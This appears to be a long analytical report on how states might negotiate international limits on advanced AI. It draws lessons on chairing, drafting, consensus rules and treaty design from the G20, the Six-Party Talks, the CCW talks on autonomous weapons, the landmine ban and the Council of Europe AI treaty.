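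The G20 tries to soften such swings with a troika, in which the previous, current and next chairs work together, but this depends on their goodwill. In late 2025 the US government announced that it would not invite South Africa, its predecessor as chair, to the 2026 meetings. That left the troika without the previous chair's experience and makes Lutnick's claim about "all" members hard to interpret.

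Britain takes over the chair in 2027 and plans to use its year for the Manchester Compact on AI safety. The members and the consensus rule will stay the same, so the subject will change mostly because Britain is in the chair. But the United States will be in the troika as the previous chair, so it will see the British plans early, and it will also have the power to block them.

### Options for the AI summits

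The AI summits have had less structure than any of these groups. In January 2025, just before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed ways to give the summits more. The research, led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits.

| Question | Options in the memo | What the memo recommends |
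|---|---|---|
| Who hosts? | Fixed rotation; bidding; rotation between regions; joint hosting | Regions take turns, and leading AI countries in each region bid |
| Who does the office work? | The host with a small team; a core team kept for several summits; an independent secretariat | A small core team alongside the host's own staff |
| How often do they meet? | Yearly, with working groups in between; about every six months; yearly, with an interim meeting | A yearly summit and an interim meeting for ministers and technical experts |

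Each hosting option has a drawback. Under fixed rotation, a country's turn may come when it is not ready. Bidding shows which governments are willing to pay, but favours rich ones. Regional rotation spreads the work more widely, although some regions have much less experience with advanced AI. Joint hosts share the costs and can teach each other, as Britain and South Korea did in 2024, but they can deadlock.

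Velasco and colleagues wanted the leading AI countries to choose hosts two years ahead and three successive hosts to plan together. Switzerland will host in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, so this part of their advice could still work, but the 16-month gap between New Delhi and Geneva is longer than they recommended.

For the office work, the memo recommends a core team, as a middle course between a host working almost alone and an independent secretariat. A host working almost alone can adapt quickly but may keep poor records. An independent secretariat would keep better records but would require long negotiations over money and staff. It could also lose trust if it belonged to the wrong organisation, and the memo notes that China is not a member of the OECD. The core team would take the series part of the way towards a standing secretariat.

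Meeting every six months lets states respond quickly to new developments, but strains governments with few officials. Yearly summits are easier to prepare for, and a smaller group could meet between them to review the science and check progress on earlier promises.

The memo was written when the first two summits looked like successes, and it was probably too hopeful about the rest of the series. It did warn that the series could lose focus. It also said that keeping governments committed would matter more than any particular design, and the Paris and New Delhi summits bore this out.

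### Four ways to share the work

A group negotiating AI limits could rotate the chair, appoint co-chairs, keep one neutral host or use a troika. Velasco and colleagues favour neutral venues but don't list a permanent neutral host among their options.

| Arrangement | Continuity | Bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Weak when terms are short, unless someone else keeps the files | Each chair can favour itself until its term ends | Passes from state to state, and is hard on small ones |
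| Co-chairs | Better, especially if their terms overlap | Each can watch the other | Shared, but coordination takes more time |
| Fixed neutral host | Strong | Low between rivals, but the host's own views never rotate away | Falls on one state unless the others contribute |
| Three-state troika | Moderate, since each state stays for three terms | Two other governments see the chair's plans early | Low, though three governments need staff at once |

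An advantage of co-chairs for AI talks is that one could come from each side of the main rivalry. Tallberg notes that co-chairs have a reason to monitor each other. But if the United States and China held the posts, any quarrel over chips or tariffs could stop the meeting from setting an agenda. Two middle powers, one trusted more in Washington and the other in Beijing, would be less likely to let such quarrels disrupt the talks, but they would also have less influence over either government.

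A host needs to be neutral on the limits under negotiation as well as between the rival states. Switzerland belongs to neither side, which makes it easier for both to attend, but the Swiss minister in charge of the 2027 summit favours minimal regulation. Tallberg suggests that states can reduce bias by electing a chair from a country with moderate or weak preferences. Such a country may be hard to find for talks on advanced AI, because any government with enough expertise to chair well has probably formed a view or adopted one from its companies.

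Dividing these jobs would therefore be safer than giving them all to one state. A neutral country could host throughout, and the others could share the cost on a fixed scale, as in 1973. Co-chairs elected for the length of the talks could manage the agenda and broker agreements, which would avoid the monthly handovers of the Conference on Disarmament. A separate point of contact could circulate the drafts.

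The archive needs more care here than in an export-control group, because a disputed sentence about a training limit could later lead to an accusation of cheating. Two governments from different sides could each keep a complete set of the documents and compare them after every round, so that the parties would discover any differences while the people who wrote the text were still at the talks.

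## How do working groups produce an agreed text?

Twenty delegations are too many to draft a text together, so working groups prepare the wording and more senior people decide whether to accept it. The table shows the usual order of steps, though talks often repeat or skip some.

| Step | What happens | Who does it without a secretariat |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | States write down what a group must produce, and by when | The full meeting, working from the chair's draft |
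| Division of subjects | Each working group takes one part of the agreement | The chair proposes the groups, and governments volunteer to lead them |
| Expert papers | Specialists set out facts and options | Ministries, national laboratories and invited outsiders |
| Rolling text | One draft combines the proposals | The group's chair, with a few diplomats from the same government |
| Brackets | Square brackets mark wording that some state rejects | The same drafters, while the states that disagree meet separately |
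| Package deal | States trade concessions across several disputes | The overall chair, or states that both sides trust |
| Political level | Ministers settle what is left and adopt the text | The full meeting, after which the point of contact circulates the result |

A narrow mandate can persuade sceptics to attend, because they concede nothing by doing so. In 1991 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but has no inspectors, set up an expert group known as VEREX. The group had UN support, so it is only a comparison for talks without a secretariat. Its task was to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint", not to negotiate them. The experts judged every measure by the same criteria, such as how much information it would give, whether it could tell forbidden work from permitted work, and how it would affect research.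 Shared criteria make it harder for a government to present a political objection as a technical one.

Negotiators put disputed wording in square brackets. A draft might read "Parties [shall] [should] suspend training [if a model fails an agreed test]". The first two brackets hold rival verbs, and the last holds a condition that some states want to delete. Ten disputes with two options each allow 1,024 texts, so negotiators try to settle related brackets together.

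Package deals help because states care about different things. Suppose state A gains 5 points from strict testing and loses 2 from sharing chips, while state B loses 2 from strict testing and gains 5 from sharing chips. Under consensus, either proposal would fail alone because one state would lose, but adopting both leaves each state 3 points better off. Negotiators protect such trades with the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, which lets a state accept one passage provisionally and keep its bargaining power for the next.

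### The Six-Party Talks, 2003–09

In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. That August, China convened talks in Beijing with North Korea, the United States, South Korea, Japan and Russia. The talks had no secretariat, and China provided the venue, chaired every round and wrote the main drafts.

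The first three rounds of the Six-Party Talks produced only statements and summaries from the chair, which the other delegations did not have to sign. The delegations returned in July 2005 after a gap of thirteen months, and Chinese diplomats wrote five drafts of a joint statement before all six governments adopted it on 19 September. North Korea committed itself to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes, and the United States affirmed that it had no intention of attacking North Korea. The others offered energy aid and agreed to discuss supplying a light-water reactor, a type of nuclear power plant, "at an appropriate time".

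That phrase removed a bracket but did not settle the underlying dispute. Within a day North Korea announced that it would not dismantle its weapons until it had the reactor, while the United States insisted that disarmament come first. A second dispute arose outside the talks when the US Treasury, four days before the joint statement, accused a Macau bank of laundering money for North Korea. The Macau authorities then froze about $25 million of North Korean funds. After a short session in November 2005, North Korea stayed away from the talks for more than a year, during which it tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

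The talks then recovered quickly. On 13 February 2007 the six governments agreed on a plan for the first steps and set up five working groups, which reported to the heads of delegation.

| Working group | Chair |
|---|---|
| Denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula | China |
| Economic and energy cooperation | South Korea |
| Peace and security in North-East Asia | Russia |
| Relations between the United States and North Korea | Those two governments |
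| Relations between Japan and North Korea | Those two governments |

In principle, progress in one group was not to affect progress in the others, though the parties would carry out all the groups' plans together. In practice, a deadlock in one group held up another when Japan refused to pay its share of the energy aid until North Korea accounted for Japanese citizens its agents had abducted decades earlier.

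The joint statement had promised "action for action", so each side matched the other's steps.

| What North Korea did | What it received |
|---|---|
| Shut down its main nuclear site at Yongbyon and let international inspectors return, July 2007 | 50,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil and the money from Macau |
| Began disabling the site, then gave China a declaration of its nuclear activities, June 2008 | Instalments of up to 950,000 more tonnes of fuel oil or equivalent aid, and an end to some US trade restrictions |
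| Resumed disabling after talks on how to check the declaration, October 2008 | Removal from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism |

Verification was the weak point. In July 2008 the six delegations agreed that experts could visit sites, review documents and interview staff. The United States also wanted to take samples for laboratory analysis, which could help show how much plutonium North Korea had made. In October the American negotiator, Christopher Hill, went to Pyongyang and returned with a partly oral understanding. Washington announced that the understanding covered sampling. A month later North Korea insisted that it had agreed in writing only to visits, documents and interviews.

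When the delegations met in Beijing on 8–11 December 2008 to write a verification protocol, North Korea would not accept sampling in the text. The delegations went home without a protocol or a date for another meeting. By early 2009 North Korea had finished eight of the eleven agreed disabling tasks and received roughly three-quarters of the energy aid. That April, after the UN Security Council condemned a rocket launch, it left the talks and expelled the inspectors, and in May it tested a second device.

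### Format and aims in the collapse

This was partly due to the format. As the sole drafter, China could keep work on a text going, and it covered disagreements with phrases that each side could read in its own way. The October understanding had no record that all six governments accepted, so two of them could publish conflicting accounts. Hill and Kim Kye-gwan, North Korea's chief negotiator, could have signed a single written version without a secretariat, though a secretariat might have insisted on one. They probably left sampling vague because a clear sentence about it would have ended the deal.

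In December, North Korea refused to put sampling in writing even though inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has a large permanent staff, were already working at Yongbyon. A lack of staff therefore doesn't explain the refusal. North Korea may never have meant to disclose everything. Its declaration covered plutonium, but in November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a modern plant for enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. American policy also shifted, from acting against the Macau bank in 2005 to helping return the money in 2007.

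The parties could have ordered the steps differently, with or without a secretariat. They left the detailed terms of verification until after many of the rewards. Once the United States had taken North Korea off the terrorism list, it had less to offer in December.

### An agreed text of undecided status

The expert group on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva had steadier support than the Six-Party Talks, because UN staff serve its meetings. In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave the group three years to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements could therefore become a treaty, a political declaration or nothing further. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group throughout. Opening its last session, he said its task was no less and no more than formulating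 these elements (United Nations, 2026).

In den Bosch later explained how the group had worked, according to an automatic transcript of the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group met formally for ten days a year, thirty days in all, and he held many informal consultations in between. At the second session of 2024, he proposed a rolling text that combined states' suggestions from the first. He credits this text with moving delegations from political positions to legal, military and technical detail.

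The text had sections called boxes, which the group could revise separately. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) describes one week in September 2025 when the chair offered new wording for Box I. Delegations discussed it on Thursday, and on Friday they turned to a suggestion from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Work continued between sessions, and in January 2026 the chair presented his team's latest changes to observers at an online meeting (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*).

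By December 2025, few brackets were left in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). One pair still surrounds the opening words of the definition, "Within the scope of the application of the CCW", which would help keep the definition from applying to talks elsewhere. The draft also includes the rule that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

The hardest bargaining came in the last two days. On 3 September 2026, In den Bosch circulated a revised draft and explained his changes, according to a transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had dropped a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which implies a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. He left the matter for possible future negotiations. Austria,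 Brazil and Belgium regretted the loss but did not block the text. He then moved four closely linked paragraphs out of the formal meeting and had delegations discuss them informally as a package that evening.

According to a United Nations transcript, on Friday he put on record how the group understood its definition. A system counts if it can choose and attack targets without human intervention, whatever its designers built it for. Türkiye then stated for the record that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, and that the word "must", which appeared in at least six paragraphs, only reflected existing ones. Statements like this let a government accept a text without accepting everyone else's interpretation of it.

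With time running out, In den Bosch stopped the clock, a practice that officially keeps a meeting on its last day. He dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

By In den Bosch's account, the agreed elements contain:

- a description of lethal autonomous weapons systems;
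- confirmation that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to them, with related prohibitions and rules;
- a requirement of human judgement and control, and ways to exercise it;
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, so that people can understand its likely effects;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

Human Rights Watch reports that changes demanded by states including Russia and the United States removed references to design and development, ethics, predictability and traceability from the text. The text also lacks a ban on systems that target people directly, which the ICRC (2026) wanted in any binding instrument. The largest omission was the legal form. The group recommended that the November review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. According to Anews, the two-year extension that followed postpones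 the group's advice on legal form until 2028.

The UN's help was mostly logistical. Its support unit circulated drafts, posted them online and sent out practical information, according to the meetings page of UNODA, the UN disarmament office. The chair's own team had a large part in the drafting. In talks without a secretariat, a capable foreign ministry could do this work if it kept the same chair for several years. The thirty formal days are only six working weeks, so a group with an urgent subject could finish much sooner, although delegations would still need time to consult their capitals.

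### An illustration: four working groups for AI

The arrangement below illustrates how states could apply the drafting sequence to limits on advanced AI. No government is known to have proposed it. UN-supported talks on cybersecurity offer a partial parallel. In July 2025 a UN working group adopted a final report that led to a permanent mechanism, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. The mechanism has thematic groups that would let practitioners and other outsiders take part, IISD reports.

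| Group | What it would draft | What it needs from the others | What company experts could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and thresholds | Units of compute, lists of tests, and figures for each limit | Advice on which limits states could check | How developers count compute and run tests |
| Incidents | Events that trigger a warning, and deadlines for sending it | A shared meaning for "model", "developer" and "loss of control" | Records of past failures, with secrets removed |
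| Verification | The declarations and checks for each limit | Draft units and thresholds | What chips and data centres can measure |
| Benefits and access | Help with computing power, models or skills for states that accept limits | A list of what the limits forbid, and a way to check how states use the help | Prices, capacity and security needs |

The definitions group would have to start first, because the verification group can't design checks for a limit without knowing its unit. Each group would then have to revise its work in response to the other's. If the definitions group chose to limit the compute used for automated research, and the verification group found no way to distinguish it from compute used for other work, the unit would have to change. A short weekly meeting of the four chairs could catch such problems before any group finished a draft that the others couldn't use.

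The incidents group could begin at the same time with a few obvious cases, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in another country. It needs shared terms but does not need a ceiling on compute. It might finish early, which would give governments a small agreement to use while the rest of the negotiations continued.

The group on benefits and access would depend most on the others, since nobody can promise computing power without knowing which uses the limits allow. Its text should still reach ministers together with the limits, because many governments care most about this kind of help and would have little reason to accept limits without it. A small package could pair a lower threshold for reporting training runs with access to shared computing power. Before anyone provides that computing power, the text should also settle how to check its use, which the Six-Party Talks failed to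 do with their rewards.

Company experts would join at the expert-paper stage, because developers know how they train their models and chip makers know what their hardware can record. They could return after each revision of the rolling text to test its wording on a real case. For example, a working group could ask three developers to count the compute used in the same sample training run, then compare their answers. If the answers differed widely, the definition of compute would need more work.

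Company representatives should leave before delegations bargain over bracketed text. A company that has almost finished a large model would gain from a threshold just above that model, while a smaller competitor might want one just below it. Without a secretariat, the group would have no independent staff to notice these interests. Companies could instead submit papers to every delegation and declare what they stood to gain, and national testing institutes or university researchers could check the claims. Companies will still withhold some information, so the verification group could ask what a chip is able to log without asking for the logs of any actual training run.

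### Preparing a text or postponing a decision

Governments that don't want limits can avoid refusing them by supporting a technical group. Everyone can point to the continuing meetings while the political decision is put off until the next year. In *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, Varella (2024) similarly complained that a minority was keeping the autonomous weapons talks from reaching any meaningful result.

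After the 2026 agreement, Russia said that it wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Türkiye had gone further just before adoption, stating that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Austria responded to such positions before the review conference, arguing that another mandate only to deliberate would not solve the remaining disputes. In den Bosch had warned in March that the talks could be "overtaken by technological developments" (*Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, The Straits Times).

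The reply is that states can't start serious negotiations without a draft. A finished draft shows what others would accept, and it can attract support before the great powers agree. In September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the rolling text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 in August 2026, and Human Rights Watch counted 76 after the September agreement. Seventy of these are parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 members. If the consensus rule keeps blocking them, they could take the text to another forum. A breakaway treaty is a risk, according to In den Bosch, but for its supporters it would make use of the work already done.

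Older technical groups support both views. From 1976, scientists from rival states met in Geneva to design a seismic network for detecting nuclear explosions. They had already tested parts of such a network by the time negotiations on a complete test ban began in 1994. VEREX's experts also finished their report, and states spent years drafting a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the convention's 2022 review conference, credits the conference with breaking "a 21-year-old deadlock", according to CBW Events. The working group created by the conference was on the seventh revision of its draft report in late August 2026.

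The test-ban scientists could wait for politics to change because the physics of an underground explosion stayed the same. AI negotiators would have less time, since a compute threshold drafted in 2027 could be far too loose by 2030, and a list of dangerous abilities could omit the most important ones. They could still prepare the parts that would go out of date slowly, such as the definitions, the form of a declaration and the procedure for changing a number, and leave the numbers blank until ministers were ready to decide. The mandate could also name the meeting at which ministers must accept the text, reject it or send it back with specific instructions, so that governments that wanted to postpone the decision would have to do so openly.

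## How are decisions taken when one state can block?

A treaty takes effect in stages. Negotiators adopt a text, governments decide whether to ratify it, and it enters into force once it meets the conditions in its text. A government that loses at one stage can still get its way at the next.

| Rule | What a major power gets | What a small state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | A veto it can use year after year | The same veto, but less ability to withstand pressure |
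| Two-thirds vote | No veto over the text, though it can refuse to join | An equal vote, which counts if many small states agree |
| Opt-out | Freedom from a rule it dislikes | The same freedom, but a weaker rule if a major power opts out |
| Entry into force only after named states ratify | A veto even if it loses the vote | Assurance that the rule won't bind it while the leaders stay free |

Consensus gets harder to reach as a group grows. If each state had a 1 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others, 20 states would agree 82 percent of the time and 128 states only 28 percent. Real governments coordinate their objections, so these figures illustrate only the trend.

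Small states sometimes use the veto. In July 1975 Malta held up the European security conference until the other 34 participants, including both superpowers, accepted a passage on reducing armed forces in the Mediterranean. But a small state that blocks for long risks losing aid or trade.

If 128 states decide by a two-thirds majority and all of them vote, 86 can adopt a text against the wishes of the rest, but they can't make the rest ratify it. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them, including India, can block it by not ratifying. Several, including the United States and China, still haven't ratified, and the treaty isn't in force.

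Opt-outs let a majority adopt a rule without binding the states that object. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which has a secretariat, voted to suspend commercial whaling. Norway objected within the time allowed, so the ban doesn't bind it. Other members could keep to the ban because Norway's whaling didn't threaten them. A cap on training compute would be harder to sustain, because China would have little reason to comply if the United States opted out.

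### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's UN-supported talks on autonomous weapons, again only a comparison, show how consensus can block a popular proposal. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations on rules for these weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, according to The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons*. News reports attribute the vote to the General Assembly, but the International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted by Anews, places it more specifically in the Assembly's First Committee, where every member state has a seat. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts some weeks later.

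A year earlier, 156 states had backed a milder resolution, which asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Support therefore grew even though the later request was stronger. But neither resolution could bind the CCW, which has 128 parties and its own rules.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to a Reuters account relayed by Khaama Press. Campaigners also wanted the treaty negotiated within a year. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus to prevent progress.

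On the first day, Russia raised a procedural objection to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, and the delegations had to continue in an informal format. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that on Thursday Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. Russia could make all these objections without arguing that machines should be free to choose whom to kill.

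Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group that follows the talks, recalled that states had used the same tactic at earlier CCW meetings, refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. It thought this helped explain why governments were reluctant to preside over the 2026 conference. The Eastern European group gave up its right to nominate a president, and a Swiss diplomat eventually took the job.

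The United States also opposed a quick move to binding rules, and proposed that any negotiations run for five years. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of a Guardian report, says diplomats told the newspaper that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, looked for a statement everyone could accept. The Americans also pointed out that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of these weapons that week. A private understanding between two leaders gives Washington more freedom than a treaty, and other states have no part in writing it.

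Under consensus, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another blocks it, so it is hard to tell how many governments privately welcomed Russia's resistance. Antena 3 lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, but it also describes European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, as supporting a new protocol or being open to one. France was trying to combine binding and non-binding measures, which may explain part of the contradiction.

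The conference ended just before 5 am on 21 November. It told states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which also relays the Guardian's reporting. An expert group has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status. A binding protocol remains possible. Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while Max Tegmark of the campaigning organisation Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year.

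The new mandate goes slightly further than the last one, since the next expert group has to work on the instrument itself, not just its elements. But the same states can block it again. Under the previous mandate, quoted by UNODA (2025), the group's agreed report went to a conference that also decides by consensus. If the parties keep this arrangement, Russia will have at least two more chances to stop a treaty by the end of 2028. The procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how well states were following the convention's existing rules, according to Anews.

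Russia vetoed a protocol that it could have declined to join. The CCW requires a state to accept at least two protocols, and the others are optional. Russia probably expected the protocol to hurt it even if it didn't join, by making its weapons less acceptable to buyers and giving critics a standard to judge it by. This gives the protocol's supporters a reason to think that a treaty without Russia would have some effect.

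Under Article 8, a majority of the convention's parties, currently 65 states, can have the UN Secretary-General call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains. The seventy parties that favoured negotiations in September would be enough, although they haven't committed to this route. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so one state could still block a protocol, though not the start of negotiations.

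### How willing states banned landmines

Thirty years earlier, governments had faced the same obstacle in the same forum and taken the issue elsewhere. In May 1996 the CCW's parties agreed by consensus to restrict anti-personnel landmines, but not to ban them. That October Canada invited sympathetic states to Ottawa to plan a ban. Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy closed the meeting by asking the diplomats, many of whom had no warning, to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated.

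The Ottawa Process had no standing secretariat. Austria wrote the drafts, and governments discussed them in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, and the South African diplomat Jacob Selebi chaired them. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental groups, took part throughout.

Two rules at Oslo protected the aim of a complete ban. A government had to endorse a declaration in favour of one before it could participate fully. Delegates would try for consensus, but could adopt the text by a two-thirds majority if they failed.

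In Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay before key obligations applied, and permission to keep the mines that protect its anti-tank mines. In the CCW it could have held up the treaty until it got some of this, but in Oslo the other states could outvote it, so they had no need to give way. The United States withdrew its proposals, and the conference adopted the treaty on 18 September without a vote. In December, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 states signed. The treaty forbids reservations, so no state can join and exempt itself from part of it. It entered into force in March 1999, after 40 ratifications.

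The United States, Russia and China have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it achieved a good deal without them. More than 160 states became parties, and they have destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines nearly ended. Even the United States hardly used them for decades, partly because of the stigma and partly because its forces had little need of them.

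The treaty was less effective at binding members that felt directly threatened. Russia laid mines on a large scale after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the United States began supplying mines to Ukraine in 2024. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawing, and Finland announced similar plans in April. All five countries border Russia. They gave formal notice between June and August, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. Ukraine also moved to suspend its obligations, although the treaty doesn't let a state at war complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends. Swissinfo counts the withdrawals among several recent setbacks for humanitarian disarmament.

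A ban on landmines was also easier to write than a limit on AI. It forbids a whole class of weapon, so the negotiators didn't have to agree on thresholds or ratios. A government could destroy its mines without waiting for a rival to do the same, since most armies had other ways to defend themselves. The 2025 withdrawals suggest that governments may leave the ban when they no longer feel safe without mines. A country that gave up frontier AI while its rivals kept building it might feel as exposed as Finland did, and much sooner.

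### How two negotiators diluted a European treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 members, is a useful comparison because it has a permanent secretariat, which might be expected to protect a text from the demands of powerful states. Between 2022 and 2024 the Council produced the first binding international treaty on AI, which deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

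Only the Council's members had votes in the negotiating committee. Yet *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that the United States, an observer, dominated the talks together with the European Commission. The United States could influence the text without a vote because other governments wanted its signature. The Commission deliberately slowed the talks until the EU's member states gave it a mandate in November 2022, and serious negotiation began only the following spring.

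The sharpest dispute was over private companies. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover them by default but let states exempt them. The United States wanted them excluded unless a state chose to include them. Congress hadn't passed general AI rules, and the Biden administration's executive order applied largely to federal agencies, so American officials said they could sign only on those terms. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position.

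The United States largely got its way. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them, and lets each government decide how to deal with other companies. The Commission secured a requirement that governments declare their choice when they ratify. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, calls the arrangement an opt-out, whereas Hoxtell calls it an opt-in. The label matters little, because a government can apply its own measures to private firms instead of the treaty's provisions.

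The two sides' positions were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly because governments that abused human rights, such as China's, could then join only if they accepted rules on their security services. But EU member states had insisted on excluding national security from the EU's own AI Act, and they didn't authorise the Commission to include it in the treaty. The United States gave way, and the final text contains the one exemption that each side refused to go without.

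The secretariat could do little about either exemption because it couldn't pass a law in Congress or change the Commission's mandate. Many governments also thought a flexible treaty with more members was better than a demanding one with few. Hoxtell reports that Germany, France, Spain and several other EU states took this view, which was easier for them because the AI Act would still apply at home.

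Civil society groups objected to the exemptions but had no seat in the group that drafted the text. Javadi attributes their exclusion to Washington. Officials told Hoxtell that, after a series of leaks, a closed group would work faster and speak more frankly. The civil society groups still helped secure a requirement that governments assess how AI systems affect human rights and democracy.

A smaller dispute, over rules for research and development, may matter more for limits on advanced AI. Campaigners wanted clear duties at that stage, but governments feared that these would stifle innovation and preferred to focus on how people use finished systems. The compromise mentions risks during development but prescribes little about them. A cap on training would bind developers at the stage where even these mostly friendly governments didn't want firm rules.

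The concessions did bring in signatures. The United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed within a year. But signing alone doesn't bind them to the treaty's provisions, and Trump's opposition to global regulation makes the United States unlikely to ratify it. The other governments may therefore have weakened the treaty for a country that never joins.

### What a treaty could do without the leaders

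A treaty without the United States and China would fail to limit the most capable systems directly. Even if its members halted development completely, about nine-tenths of the computing power counted by the UN's scientific panel would keep running, and some developers would probably move. The members could still put pressure on the countries outside.

States that want limits can best press a blocking state through the supply chain for AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies other essential equipment and chemicals. These countries could agree to sell only to buyers whose governments had accepted the limits. Similarly, parties to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, stopped importing the restricted chemicals from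 countries outside the treaty, which gave hesitant governments a reason to join.

The Montreal Protocol had American support from the start, though, and an AI supply agreement would largely target American companies, since China already can't buy ASML's best machines. The United States could retaliate, because those machines contain American parts and because South Korea and Japan depend on American military protection. Taiwan, which makes most of the leading AI chips, would have trouble signing, since few governments recognise it as a state. And chips already in data centres would keep working for years.

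Members can also use access to their customers as leverage. A group that included the EU could bar companies from selling models there that had not met the group's conditions. American developers want European customers, so some would comply, and they might apply the same precautions everywhere to avoid running two systems. But a rule about sales wouldn't cover a model that a company trains and keeps for its own research. A developer could also delay releasing its newest model in Europe, as companies have sometimes done.

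Norms work more slowly. A ban can make investors, engineers and insurers uneasy about a technology even in countries that reject the ban, as happened with landmines. But armies could give up mines without losing much. Leaders who believe advanced AI will decide the balance of power have much more to lose, and foreign criticism would probably influence them less than an accident at home.

### Choosing between two failures

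If negotiators can't get both a strong text and every major power, Javadi would prefer a binding UN treaty with fewer members, who could try to bring in the others later. He recognizes the risk that the others will stay out, as all nine nuclear-armed states have done with the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The landmine treaty gained more than 40 members after its signing ceremony, but the three largest military powers have not joined.

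A rough calculation helps compare the two failures. Suppose a weak text that every major power signs lowers the risk from advanced AI by 5 percent everywhere, while a strong text halves the risk where it applies but covers only 10 percent of the world's computing power. If risk is proportional to computing power, the strong text also lowers the total by 5 percent. It does worse than the weak one if developers move to states that haven't signed, and better if its members can use their supply chains to influence those states. If the weak text merely records what companies already do, it doesn't lower the risk, and almost any strong text would do better.

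A weak cap on training compute that includes both the United States and China would keep officials meeting, and they could strengthen it after an accident. Under a consensus rule, however, either country could block the change. If politics changed, the two countries could still join a strong cap adopted without them, provided the members had kept its limits up to date.

A condition on entry into force could let willing states write a strong treaty without being bound by it alone. They could adopt the treaty by a two-thirds vote and delay its entry into force until the ratifying states held a set share of the world's AI computing power. The Montreal Protocol similarly required ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

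With the UN panel's shares of 75 percent for the United States and 15 for China, the choice of percentage decides who has a veto:

| Share needed | Whose ratification is indispensable |
|---|---|
| 25 percent or less | Neither the United States nor China |
| More than 25 and up to 85 percent | The United States |
| More than 85 percent | Both |

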